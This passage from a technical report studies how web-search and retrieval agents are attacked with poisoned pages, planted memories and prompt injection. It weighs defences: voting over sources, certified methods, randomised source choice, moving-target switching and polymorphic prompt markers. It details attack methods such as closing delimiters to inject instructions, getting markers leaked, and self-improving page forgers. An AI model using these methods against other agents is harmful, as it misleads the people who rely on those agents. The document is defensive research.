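3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
4. The model writes the final answer from the keywords with high counts, without seeing the passages again.

A malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer, so it adds at most one to any count. In another version, the model writes a single answer word by word, and the system combines all the groups' next-word probabilities at each step. A probability can't exceed 1, which again limits each group's influence.

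These limits let Xiang and colleagues prove results that hold whatever the attacker writes. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, they proved that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct under attack. Most of their tests allowed one malicious passage in ten. With no attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

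The method works only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, because an honest page that doesn't address the question adds no vote for the correct answer. Suppose that half of the 16 honest sources in the 20-source example contain nothing about the supplier. The chance that a draw of five contains more poisoned sources than useful ones rises from 3.2% to 15.8%, and the two are equal in another 20% of draws. The attacker's pages always address the question, so a search on a topic that few pages cover favours the attacker even when most pages on the web are honest.

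*SMSR* (2026), which studies attacks on agents' stored memories, shows how a minority of poisoned answers can win a vote that compares answers as text. The poisoned answers repeat the same claim in nearly the same words, while the honest answers differ in wording and split their vote. Voting on verdicts instead of text cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, but the attack still succeeded 37.8% of the time. The purchasing agent should therefore classify each source's answer as "approve", "reject" or "no information" before counting.

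### Newer methods with guarantees

RobustRAG is slow because the model has to answer once per group. Two methods from 2026 compare the documents mathematically and call the main model only once.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retrieve eight texts and form all 56 possible sets of three. They turn each set into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the smallest region that contains more than half of the 56. They use the set at the centre of that region as the evidence. They reason that if most sets contain no poisoned text, the centre should lie among the clean ones.

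With one poisoned text, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, which is a majority. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. Requiring most sets to be clean is much stricter than requiring most texts to be clean.

On Natural Questions with the small model Mistral-7B, an attack on 20% of the retrieved texts succeeded 46% of the time with no defence, 9% with RobustRAG and 1% with PRA-RAG. RobustRAG answered slightly more questions correctly under attack (66% versus 62%), but it took 27 seconds per question, compared with 6 for PRA-RAG.

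PRA-RAG's guarantee limits the angle by which an attacker can shift the embedding, but it doesn't cover the answer either. In that test the limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity. The low attack success rate is an experimental result that the proof does little to support.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate small model, the surrogate encoder, to measure how each document changes the representation of the question. It removes the part of the change that all the documents share, finds the centre of what remains, and discards the outliers. The main model then receives at most half of the retrieved documents. Quan and colleagues prove that none of these are poisoned if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned and the poisoned ones lie far enough from the honest ones in the encoder's representation.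 A designer can't check in advance whether a new attack will meet the distance condition.

When one document in ten was poisoned and the model was Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 38% to 3%, compared with 6% for RobustRAG. It took about twice as long as an undefended system and a third as long as RobustRAG. But discarding half the evidence can lower accuracy. With no attack, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. The defence also weakened as the attacker planted more documents. With two poisoned documents, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time, but from about four onwards, wrong answers began to outnumber right ones.

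The method assumes that the attacker can't query the surrogate encoder. Four different encoders gave similar results, so a designer could probably keep the choice secret or draw one at random for each question. Randomising the encoder would reduce the quality of the results less than drawing worse sources, though nobody has tested it.

### Sources that agree because one person wrote them

In March 2026, television investigators in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it online. Several chatbots then recommended it, according to Bi and colleagues. An agent that cross-checked claims about Apollo-9 would have found plenty of support for them in the fake material.

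All the voting methods depend on the sources being independent. In the 20-source example, suppose six of the 16 honest sites copy their reviews from one of the four poisoned ones. Ten of the 20 now carry the false claim, and its chance of winning a vote of five rises from 3.2% to 50% with no extra work by the attacker.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG against several planted documents that support the same false answer. With three of these among ten retrieved documents and GPT-4o as the model, the attack succeeded 24–30% of the time, depending on the question set, which is almost the same as the 22–32% with no defence. RobustRAG helped the weaker Llama-2-13B more, cutting the rate from 68–74% to 20–33%, but with five planted documents the attack on that model still succeeded 62–76% of the time. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*,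 Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) also note that RobustRAG becomes less effective as the number of poisoned texts grows, and they propose tracing and deleting such texts after a user reports a wrong answer.

GuardRAG treats close agreement among retrieved documents as a warning sign. It retrieves twice as many documents as usual, removes near-copies, groups the rest by similarity, and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. The attack succeeded at most 8% of the time with five planted documents and GPT-4o. An attacker who knew the method and varied the wording of the planted documents succeeded 23% of the time against Llama-2-13B.

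Honest sources can also agree closely. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to an unpoisoned collection, GuardRAG deleted more than a third of the good documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Voting methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability, while GuardRAG treats it as a sign of poisoning. Both are sometimes wrong, because the text alone doesn't show whether five people wrote five reviews or one person wrote them all. The agent needs information from outside the text, such as who owns each site, when the pages appeared, and whether they cite a common source.

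Asking the agent to be more careful doesn't solve this either. Bi and colleagues tested ten agents on shopping questions, using 72,039 real pages and 770 poisoned ones. The poisoned pages made the same false claims across tests, sometimes without support and sometimes with invented ratings, certificates and user feedback. Agents got worse at recognising false evidence as the apparent support grew. They were less likely to endorse the fake brand when they searched over several rounds than when they read a fixed set of pages. Prompts that urged caution led to more checking, but an agent that had already accepted a false claim rarely dropped it after checking. This is a reason to have the software enforce cross-checking, by isolating the sources and counting the answers, rather than leaving it to the model's judgement.

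### Blocking, screening and ranking by origin

The simplest defence that doesn't involve randomness or voting is to stop the agent from reading pages that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent didn't search for replacements. The average score a grading model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale.

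The score shows almost no loss in quality, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it is insensitive to which sources the model uses and mostly reflects how well the model writes. A report on cancelling a broadband contract could lose the one useful tip from a former customer and still read just as well. A designer should instead check whether the answers remain correct on questions where forums are known to help. A list of eight sites also misses smaller forums and does nothing about websites that attackers own.

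Screening is meant to remove the planted text while keeping the sites. One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, because some older attacks used garbled strings to fool retrievers. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 ordinary ones and found that the poisoned text was more fluent, so the filter would have thrown out real comments and kept the fake ones. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much, because fluency separated the two groups poorly and the reversed filter would penalise people who write well.

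Having a language model judge each user-editable snippet would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and judging every retrieved page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The WARP study gives these figures but doesn't test how many planted snippets such a judge would catch.

The study also included an attempt to detect the attack from the finished report. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. This comparison favours the attacker, because answers to the same question should be more alike than answers to different ones. Still, checking overall similarity is unlikely to reveal one added recommendation.

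Screening can miss plain false statements. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests this on an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. Karunanidhi added 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, to Aegis, his company's own memory system. They made up 1.2% of its contents, and the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens everything before storing it, and the screen catches 83% of indirect prompt injections in a standard test, but it blocked none of the false memories. A false number looks just like a true one, so a screen could catch it only if it already had the right answer.

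Aegis also ranks memories by provenance, meaning where they came from. Each memory's score is a weighted sum that includes its similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of its origin. At the default settings, similarity had a weight of 0.60 and trust a weight of 0.15, and ordinary memories scored 0.7 higher on trust than untrusted ones. An untrusted memory could make up this difference if its similarity score was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false memories used wording close to that of the questions, which made their similarity scores 0.32 higher. Accuracy was 31.7% with the defence and 30% without it, a difference within chance variation.

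Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the handicap to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But this setting excluded almost all untrusted memories. In another test with no attack, the true answers came from untrusted sources. The agent retrieved none of them, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. A web agent with the same rule would ignore a forum thread even when it was the only page with the answer.

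Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works, though he measured only two settings. He suggests capping the share of untrusted material instead, but hasn't built or tested this. A cap fits well with voting, because if at most two of the agent's five sources can be user-editable, an attacker who can only edit such pages never controls a majority, however many they poison. If the forum thread is the only source, the agent can still read it and report that nothing else supports it.

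### A rule for choosing

For a given question, the designer can have the agent work through these steps in order and stop at the first one that applies.

1. **A good enough source that outsiders can't edit:** read it every time.
2. **Only one independent source, or none:** report that the claim is unconfirmed. Sites that share an owner or copy one another count as one source.
3. **Two independent sources:** read both, and pass the question to a person if they disagree.
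4. **Three or more, and the agent can afford to read them all:** get a separate verdict from each and take a vote, with user-editable pages limited to a minority.
5. **More sources than the agent can read:** draw a fresh random set for each question, apply the same limit on user-editable pages, and vote. If the budget allows only one source, use the single-source probabilities from the Stackelberg model.

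In steps 4 and 5, sources with no information don't count towards the majority. If too few remain, the agent should go back to step 2 or 3. For a supplier that opened last month, a draw of five sources might return the supplier's website, two directories that copied its text, a forum thread about another company and one customer review. These include at most two independent sources, or one if the owner wrote the review.

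## Changing the agent's setup over time: moving-target defence

Moving-target defence means changing a system's configuration over time so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. A purchasing agent that draws five sources at random for each supplier still uses the same list, search engine and model month after month, which gives an attacker time to work out what is on the list. With moving-target defence, the company would replace the list every few weeks.

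Moving-target defence comes from network security, where defenders change things like network addresses and operating systems. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes any such defence by its set of configurations, how it chooses the next one, and when it switches. The survey argues that the defence has to choose the next configuration at random, because an attacker who watches for long enough will learn any fixed sequence.

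### What to move, and how far

| What changes | What the attacker's knowledge no longer covers | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Source pool | Which sites are worth poisoning | Checking that the new sites are accurate |
| Search engine or index | Which pages rank highly | A second supplier, and different results |
| Model | The names it makes up and the queries it tends to write | Testing the whole agent again |
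| Prompt layout | How the prompt marks off outside text | Almost nothing |
| Visiting schedule | When to make a short-lived edit | Some information arrives later |
| Network identity | How to recognise the agent and show it a special page | Honest sites may turn away an unfamiliar visitor |

The random copying order that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia snapshots belongs under the visiting schedule.

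A change helps only if an attack on the old setup fails on the new one. Sengupta and colleagues cite work showing that moving-target defences work better when the configurations share fewer weaknesses. Switching between two search products that buy their results from the same index, for example, may do little, because both return much the same pages.

### Forged answers in the domain name system

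The closest precedent is the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name like example.com into a numerical network address. A server called a resolver looks up names for its users by sending a query to the name server responsible for the domain. It accepts the first matching reply and stores the answer. An attacker who can't see the query can still send a forged reply. If that reply matches and arrives first, the resolver will direct its users to the attacker's address until the stored answer expires.

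To match a question, a reply must carry the same 16-bit transaction number, which has 65,536 possible values. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) gives the average number of guesses as 32,768. The reply must also arrive at the port (a numbered channel on the resolver's machine) that the question came from. Many resolvers always used port 53, while most picked a port at startup and kept it. Picking that port at random gave little protection, because an attacker who could watch any name server the resolver contacted could see the port in the incoming question.

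Resolvers store answers and don't send another query for the same name until the stored answer expires, which had limited the number of attempts. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way round this. The attacker requests a series of names that don't exist from the resolver, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each request triggers a new query and gives the attacker another chance to guess, and one successful forgery can take over the whole domain.

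The main remedy was to choose a new random port for every question. Hubert and van Mook give the chance that one attempt succeeds as

(D × R × W) / (N × P × I)

where D is the number of identical questions awaiting a reply, R is the number of forged replies per second, W is the time in seconds before the real reply arrives, N is the number of name servers, P is the number of ports and I is the number of transaction numbers. Take one question, 650,000 forged replies per second, a tenth of a second and two name servers. With a single known port, the attacker succeeds about half the time. With 64,000 possible ports, the chance falls to about 1 in 129,000.

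This protection held up in practice until 2020, when *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded*, by Man, Qian and colleagues, showed how to discover the port separately. Guessing the port and the transaction number together means searching about 4.3 billion combinations, while guessing them one at a time takes at most 65,536 + 65,536 = 131,072 attempts.

Their method used a side channel, an indirect leak of information. A computer normally sends back an error message when a packet reaches a closed port, but Linux limited these messages to bursts of 50. The attacker sends packets to 50 ports under forged return addresses, then sends one packet from their real address to a port known to be closed. If all 50 ports were closed, the error messages have used up the limit and the attacker gets no reply. If an error message comes back, at least one of the 50 was open.

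The researchers could test up to 1,000 ports per second and delay the real reply for several seconds. More than 34% of the open resolvers on the internet were vulnerable, as were 85% of popular public services. *SAD DNS*, a notice from ISC, which maintains the resolver software BIND, recommends an operating system update that makes the limit on error messages unpredictable too.

A search agent can leak its setup one part at a time in the same way. Three search engines and ten source pools make 30 combinations, but an attacker who reads the company's rejection letters may be able to identify the pool, leaving only three engines to consider. Small sets of options are also easy to narrow down. Man and colleagues note that choosing among a domain's name servers adds only two or three bits of randomness, and that an attacker can make some servers fail until the resolver always uses the one that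 remains. An agent that falls back on a default source whenever another site is slow has a similar weakness.

### Too few memory layouts

Operating systems use randomness to protect programs too. To exploit a bug in a program, an attacker often needs to know where particular code sits in memory. Address space layout randomisation puts that code somewhere different each time the program starts.

In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues at Stanford University showed how little this achieved on 32-bit Linux machines, where the address an attacker needed could have only 16 bits of randomness. Their attack on the Apache web server tried addresses one by one and succeeded after 216 seconds on average. A wrong guess crashed only one copy of the server, and the replacement copy had the same memory layout, so the attacker could rule out each failed address.

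Changing the memory layout after every guess would barely have helped. An attacker who never repeats a guess needs about 32,768 guesses on average to find a fixed value among 65,536. If the value changes after every guess, the average rises to 65,536. This only doubles the attacker's work, which adds one bit of security. The later move to 64-bit machines allowed many more layouts.

Changing the setup protects against an attacker who learns it, but does little against one who guesses. If the purchasing agent has four separate source pools, an attacker who poisons one at random has a one-in-four chance of picking the one in use, however often the agent switches.

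### Moving faster than the attacker

Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, state the timing condition in a formula. If the defender keeps a setup for a period τ and the attack takes time ξ to work, the attacker's gain in that period is

max(0, τ − ξ) × R

where R is the gain per unit of time after the attack succeeds. The attacker gains nothing if the defender moves before the attack is ready.

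For an attack on a search agent, ξ includes the time it takes to learn which sources the agent uses, plant the text, and wait for a search engine to index it. The example uses invented delays to compare text planted on a new website with text planted in a comment on a popular thread.

| Stage | New website | Comment on an existing thread |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which sources the agent uses | 3 days | 3 days |
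| Write and post the text | 2 days | 1 day |
| Wait for the search engine to index it | 15 days | 2 days |
| Total delay | 20 days | 6 days |

If the attacker starts again as soon as the agent moves to a new source pool, the planted text is in place for a fraction 1 − ξ/τ of the time, or never if τ is shorter than ξ.

| Agent changes pool every | New website in place | Comment in place |
|---|---|---|
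| 30 days | 33% of the time | 80% of the time |
| 14 days | never | 57% of the time |
| 7 days | never | 14% of the time |
| 5 days | never | never |

Changing the setup every two weeks would defeat the attack that uses a new website but not the one that uses a comment, so the designer has to plan for the fastest attack. Real delays are hard to determine. Guerra and colleagues found their invented stories in chatbots' answers 25 days after publishing them, but they didn't check earlier. Attackers are also getting faster. Sengupta and colleagues describe a test that switched a server's operating system every 60 to 300 seconds. The 300-second interval worked well against human experts but less well against automated attacks, and attackers can now automate the study of a search agent too.

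The table also assumes that the agent never returns to an old pool. In the model by Li and colleagues, every move restores the defender's control of the system, but a poisoned page stays where it is. If the agent moves at random among four pools, a page planted in one of them is still there when the agent returns. In the long run, the agent uses the poisoned pool a quarter of the time, just as if it had picked a pool at random for each supplier. An attacker who poisons all four pools can ignore the schedule.

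Network defenders have faced the same problem. Sengupta and colleagues describe an attacker who collects the addresses of all the servers that a defence switches between, then floods them simultaneously. The proposed solution was to keep replacing the servers with new ones. This is harder for a search agent, because good new sources on a subject are much scarcer than new servers.

Switching setups does not protect against poisoned pages that stay relevant under all of them. If a forum thread comes up in 70% of runs under each of the four setups, its exposure is 70% however often the agent switches. A page that comes up in 70% of runs under one setup and none under the others has an average exposure of 0.7 / 4 = 17.5%, if the agent uses each setup equally often. Before relying on switching, a designer should therefore combine the logs from all the setups and measure top-k coverage across them.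 Changing the agent's software may not be enough, since different agents in the WARP study had some recurring pages in common.

### Polymorphic prompts

Few researchers have tried moving-target defence on language-model agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) put only about five of 92 papers on defences (5.4%) in this category, the smallest of ten. It also warns that such defences can make agents much less reliable.

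*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) introduces Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), one of the more developed proposals. Many applications put markers such as brackets around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can write a closing bracket followed by an instruction, which then seems to come from the developer. For each request, PPA draws a different pair of markers from a list of 84, most of them long strings of symbols with labels such as BEGIN and END.

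For an attacker who has the list and guesses a pair, Wang and colleagues give the chance of success as

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

where n is the number of pairs and p is the average chance that the attack works even with the wrong guess. With 100 pairs and p = 5%, this comes to 5.95%. A million pairs would only bring it down to 5%. Beyond a certain point, a longer list adds almost nothing, and security depends on how well the model respects markers that the attacker hasn't guessed.

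Wang and colleagues tried 1,200 attack texts five times each on four models that were summarising text. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but about 4% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 8% on Llama 3.3. The study doesn't compare PPA with one good pair of markers used every time, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from the variation. The wording of the instruction around the markers also mattered. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same list, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best wording and 95% with the worst.

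In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the list with a new pair of markers for each request. On Llama 3.3, an attack text that used disguised spelling and an urgent tone succeeded 88% of the time against the list and 38% against the new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack text was the same every time and the model never revealed its markers in these runs, so the attack didn't exploit repeated markers. The improvement on Llama may have come from the format of the new markers rather than from changing them for each request.

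Generating new markers has a clearer benefit when the model leaks them. One text contained an instruction to repeat the markers, and the model did so every time under both methods. The attacker could reuse a leaked pair from the list later, but a newly generated pair was useless after the request in which it leaked.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of attack texts. Attacks that split an instruction into pieces succeeded 1.6% of the time on Llama 3.3 in the original study, but Dorzhiev and Liu's single example of such an attack succeeded 87% of the time against the list.

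Neither study used an attacker who learns from failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI system that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds against nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. PPA relies on the model to respect the markers, so it may well fail too.

PPA varies the prompt but not the search. The agent still sends the same queries and opens the same pages, and putting unpredictable markers around a fake review doesn't show the agent that it is fake. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested other defences and found that even those that blocked unauthorised actions did little when the planted text gave the agent false facts to reason from.

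### Moving the search itself

Nobody seems to have published a test of an agent that switches search engines or source pools over time. The closest experiments compare keyword-based and embedding-based search methods on closed collections of documents.

In *RAGuard* (2026), false rewrites of genuine documents had no measured success against keyword search when they made up 5% to 20% of the collection, and succeeded 1.1% of the time at 30%. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a hybrid search that scores documents on keywords and embeddings. The hybrid search stopped all 50 attacks optimised for embeddings alone. But attackers who also added the right keywords succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, and did best when the search gave keywords the most weight.

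Changing the search method can therefore ruin an attack built for the old one, but an attacker who knows the alternatives can prepare for them. On the web this may take no special effort, since an ordinary forum post about a supplier already has the right keywords and meaning. These results also favour using a hybrid search every time over alternating between its two parts. A planted document has to score well enough on both keywords and meaning to get through a hybrid search, but if the agent alternates, the document only has to suit the method in use that day.

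A designer can check how different two setups are with the method in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). The researchers build poisoned documents for one retriever, add them unchanged to the collections that other retrievers search, and see whether those retrievers return them. If they do, switching between the retrievers won't help much.

### Choosing a schedule when switching has a cost

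Moving to a new source pool takes work, because someone has to check the new sources and test the agent again. Suppose each move costs m, and planted text costs the company L for each day that it is in place. Using the timing formula, the average cost per day is

[L × max(0, τ − ξ) + m] / τ

Take the comment on the forum thread, with ξ = 6 days, and let L be £100.

| Agent changes pool | Cost per day if a move costs £300 | Cost per day if a move costs £900 |
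|---|---|---|
| Every 6 days | £50 | £150 |
| Every 30 days | £90 | £110 |
| Never | £100 | £100 |

In this simple case, the designer should either move just as the attack becomes ready or not move at all. Moving is worthwhile if m is less than L × ξ, which is £600 here. It is more worthwhile against a slower attack, because each move gives more days of safety.

Li and colleagues solve a fuller version as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker knows the defender's strategy and the previous setup, but not the current one. The time each attack takes is random, and the cost of a move depends on both the old and new setups. Their algorithm chooses how long to stay in each setup and the probability of moving to each of the others.

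They tested it on a simulated web application with four combinations of programming language and database. When the switching cost was low, the best plan switched often and unpredictably between the two combinations that suffered least from attacks. As the cost rose, the plan kept each combination for as long as the model allowed, and eventually it stopped switching altogether. In a version with fixed periods and high switching costs, the plan sometimes reached a new combination through an intermediate one, because the two smaller changes cost 11 units in total and the direct change cost 12.

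An earlier paper, *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016), presents a model that lets the designer set a weight for switching costs. A weight of zero ignores these costs and gives the most secure strategy, while a weight of one makes them as important as security. The paper recommends a low weight for a bank. A company whose agent approves large payments has the same reason to choose a low weight, provided it has enough good sources to move between.

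The agent can also switch in response to events. Sengupta and colleagues review some defences that switch when they detect an attack. The purchasing agent, for example, could drop a source pool as soon as somebody finds a fake review in it. This avoids unnecessary switches, but the agent won't switch if nobody notices the fake review.

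## How attackers get round randomness, and how to test for it

An attacker who can't predict which sources an agent will pick can still plant a poisoned page and wait for the agent to pick it by chance. The strongest case against relying on randomness comes from research on image classifiers (programs that label pictures), where randomised defences have a poor record.

### Randomised image classifiers

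An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photo by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Many proposed defences randomly alter each photo before classifying it, for example by rotating it or adding noise, in the hope that nobody can tailor an attack to an alteration they can't predict. Researchers usually judge these defences by robust accuracy, the share of photos the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

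Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*) retested five randomised defences that others had broken by averaging over many random alterations at each step of the attack. They used ordinary attacks, designed for classifiers with no randomness, without the averaging. After they adjusted some settings, these attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

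Stronger randomness hindered the attacker, but it also made the classifier mislabel ordinary pictures. Designers fix that by training the classifier on altered pictures until it labels them correctly. Gao and colleagues proved for a simple case, and confirmed in experiments, that the better the classifier gets at this, the less the randomness protects it. An attacker can ignore an alteration that never changes the label.

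*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) also argues that randomness helps attackers who can try repeatedly. If a randomised classifier labels a certain picture correctly with probability p, and makes a fresh draw each time, the chance that it is right on all of N attempts is pᴺ. With p = 0.9, that is 35% after ten attempts, and it keeps falling with more. A classifier with a fixed seed does equally well on average on a single attempt, but it gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by sending the same picture again. The paper calls the advantage from repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

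They also made fixed-seed versions of three published defences and attacked them. Two were about as robust as the random originals. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise every time and 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds raised it to 83%, and three seeds did as well as full randomness. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection came from the cleaning, not the unpredictability.

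Later tests make that conclusion look too strong. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces how DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell. Its designers first reported 70.64%, but two other teams got about 46% with better attacks. When the attacker also knew every random draw, accuracy was 16.8%. On these figures, keeping the draws secret added about 29 percentage points, more than the rest of the defence contributed. Fixing the seed probably seemed to reduce robustness only slightly in 2023 because the attack was too weak to exploit it.

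Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, examined what happens when an attacker learns some of the defence's random draws. A version that used randomness both when adding noise and when removing it kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the draws used to add noise. A version that used randomness only when adding noise lost almost all its robustness once those draws leaked.

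DiffPure's falling score does support another point from Lucas and colleagues, that randomness misleads evaluators. An attack on a randomised system may fail because the system is sound, or because random variation keeps the attacker from seeing which changes help. They recommend that anyone proposing a randomised defence also test a version without the randomness.

### What carries over to search

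The argument about repeated attempts applies to search agents, and repetition costs the attacker even less. Someone attacking a classifier has to send the picture again, while a planted page meets every later run without further effort. In the earlier example, where the agent draws five of 20 sources and the attacker has poisoned four, poisoned sources make up most of the draw 3.2% of the time. With fresh, independent draws, the chance that this happens at least once in N runs is

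1 − (1 − 0.032)ᴺ

This comes to 28% after 10 runs, passes 50% at the 22nd, and reaches 96% after 100.

Fixing DiffPure's random seed did little harm because it still cleaned up pictures, but this finding doesn't carry over to agents that gather information. An agent that always reads the same five sources has no similar protection once an attacker learns which five they are.

The attacker is also in a different position from someone attacking a classifier, who can study the defence first and then craft one picture that still works after most of the random alterations. With pre-positioning, the attacker has to choose which pages to poison before the agent makes its random draw, and a poisoned page has no effect if it isn't drawn.

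Gao and colleagues accept that randomness helps against attackers who have few attempts and limited knowledge. They suggest using it better by splitting a task into independent parts that the model handles well and choosing among those at random, so that the attacker has to defeat all of them. Drawing from independent sources is close to this approach. The honest sources mostly agree about a supplier, so the draw has little effect on the verdict when nobody is attacking, but it has a large effect on whether the agent reads the planted text.

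### One disaster or many small errors

The agent can pick its sources by combining the supplier's name with a secret number, as described earlier. It then uses the same five sources whenever it checks that supplier, instead of making a fresh draw each time. The table compares the options when a supplier has poisoned four of the 20 sources and the agent checks it 100 times.

| How the agent picks its five sources | Average number of checks with a poisoned majority | Chance of at least one |
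|---|---|---|
| The same five, known to the attacker | 100 | 100% |
| The same five, kept secret | 3.2 | 3.2% |
| A fresh draw for each check | 3.2 | 96% |

The top row assumes that the attacker poisons at least three of the five. Keeping one secret draw for all 100 checks produces the same average number of errors as making a fresh draw for each check. But with a single draw, the attacker usually wins none of the checks, and 3.2% of the time wins all 100.

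When a shopping assistant answers the same question for 100 people, each error harms one person, so the average error rate matters most. Randomising cuts the number of people misled from 100 to about three, and the argument about repeated attempts doesn't justify giving up that reduction.

For a company that might send a large payment after a single approval, the chance of at least one error matters most. If a rejected supplier can reapply without limit and gets a fresh draw of sources each time, it will probably be approved eventually. The company can limit reapplications, let a rejection stand until a person reviews it, or keep the same draw for each supplier. If it keeps the same draw, the draw has to stay secret, so the rejection letter can't name the sources.

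To keep the chance of any error in 100 runs down to 1%, the company needs a risk of about 0.01% per run, which is difficult to achieve. Reading nine sources instead of five is enough if the attacker can poison only four. The company can also require human approval for irreversible actions.

### Other ways round, and what they leave in the logs

Attackers can poison more pages. With six of the 20 sources poisoned instead of four, the chance of a poisoned majority in a draw of five rises from 3.2% to 13%, and with eight it reaches 30%. If the agent saves a copy of every page it reads, this kind of campaign may show up as an unusual claim that first appears on several sources within a few days.

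An attacker who can edit only one page can try to make it relevant to more queries. The designer can look for this by repeating the recurrence measurement and comparing the result with an earlier baseline. A page is worth checking if it used to appear for two questions in a group and now appears for nine, or if it starts appearing for unrelated topics.

Influencing the agent's next query is harder to stop. A single poisoned page can't win a vote of five, but it can still lead the agent to the attacker's site. The risk of a poisoned majority is only 3.2%, but at least one of the five sources is poisoned in 72% of draws, and an agent that follows up every lead will then follow a planted one. The agent can reduce this problem by giving each source and any pages it leads to a single vote between them. The log should record where each name in a query came from. A name that wasn't in the user's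 question, came from one page, and leads mostly to sites with the same owner is a warning sign.

An attacker may also be able to find out which random choices the agent made. Between September and October 2025, Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi noticed that ChatGPT's website sent a detailed record of each search to the user's browser. Any logged-in user could use the browser's developer tools to see the search queries, the web addresses retrieved, the citations, and the output of an internal classifier that judged whether more searching was needed. OpenAI first classed their report as informational, not as a security vulnerability. It later confirmed the exposure and removed most of the classifier data, but left the queries, addresses and citations accessible because the website uses them to display results.

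This record shows an attacker how the agent handles the attacker's own questions, which helps in estimating the policy. It doesn't show what the agent drew for somebody else. That difference matters because the Stackelberg mixture still protects against an attacker who knows the probabilities, but not against one who sees a draw before the agent has read the pages. (Even with the records from hundreds of test questions, Guerra and colleagues couldn't work out a reliable rule for how ChatGPT writes its queries.)

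Web traffic can also reveal a random draw, much as error messages revealed the port in the DNS attack. An attacker who owns one of the 20 sites can see when the agent visits. If the agent reads its sources one at a time over an hour, the attacker can respond to that visit by editing other pages before the agent reaches them. Downloading all five pages at once and reading them afterwards prevents this.

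The designer can check whether the agent's random draws have leaked by comparing how often sources are edited. If the draws are secret, sources that the agent has drawn but not yet read should change no more often than those it didn't draw. If they change clearly more often, that suggests somebody knows which sources the agent will read.

### Attackers who learn from failure

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improving attack on search agents. A language model compares runs in which a forged page worked with runs in which it failed, then rewrites its strategy for forging pages. The system keeps up to ten strategies and improves them over three rounds. The agent had no help in the first round, but in later rounds its instructions described the previous round's strategies. The researchers tested five models on three sets of 100 test questions that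 each take several searches to answer.

An attack counted as successful if the agent relied on the forged page or refused to answer because its sources conflicted. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and question set, for the self-improving attack and two fixed ones.

| Attack | Relied on the forged page | Refused to answer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap (changes a fact in a real page) | 9% | 12% | 21% |
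| AuthChain (writes a persuasive page for the question) | 51% | 5% | 56% |
| Self-improving, round 1 | 27% | 48% | 75% |
| Self-improving, round 2 | 16% | 49% | 64% |
| Self-improving, round 3 | 16% | 49% | 65% |

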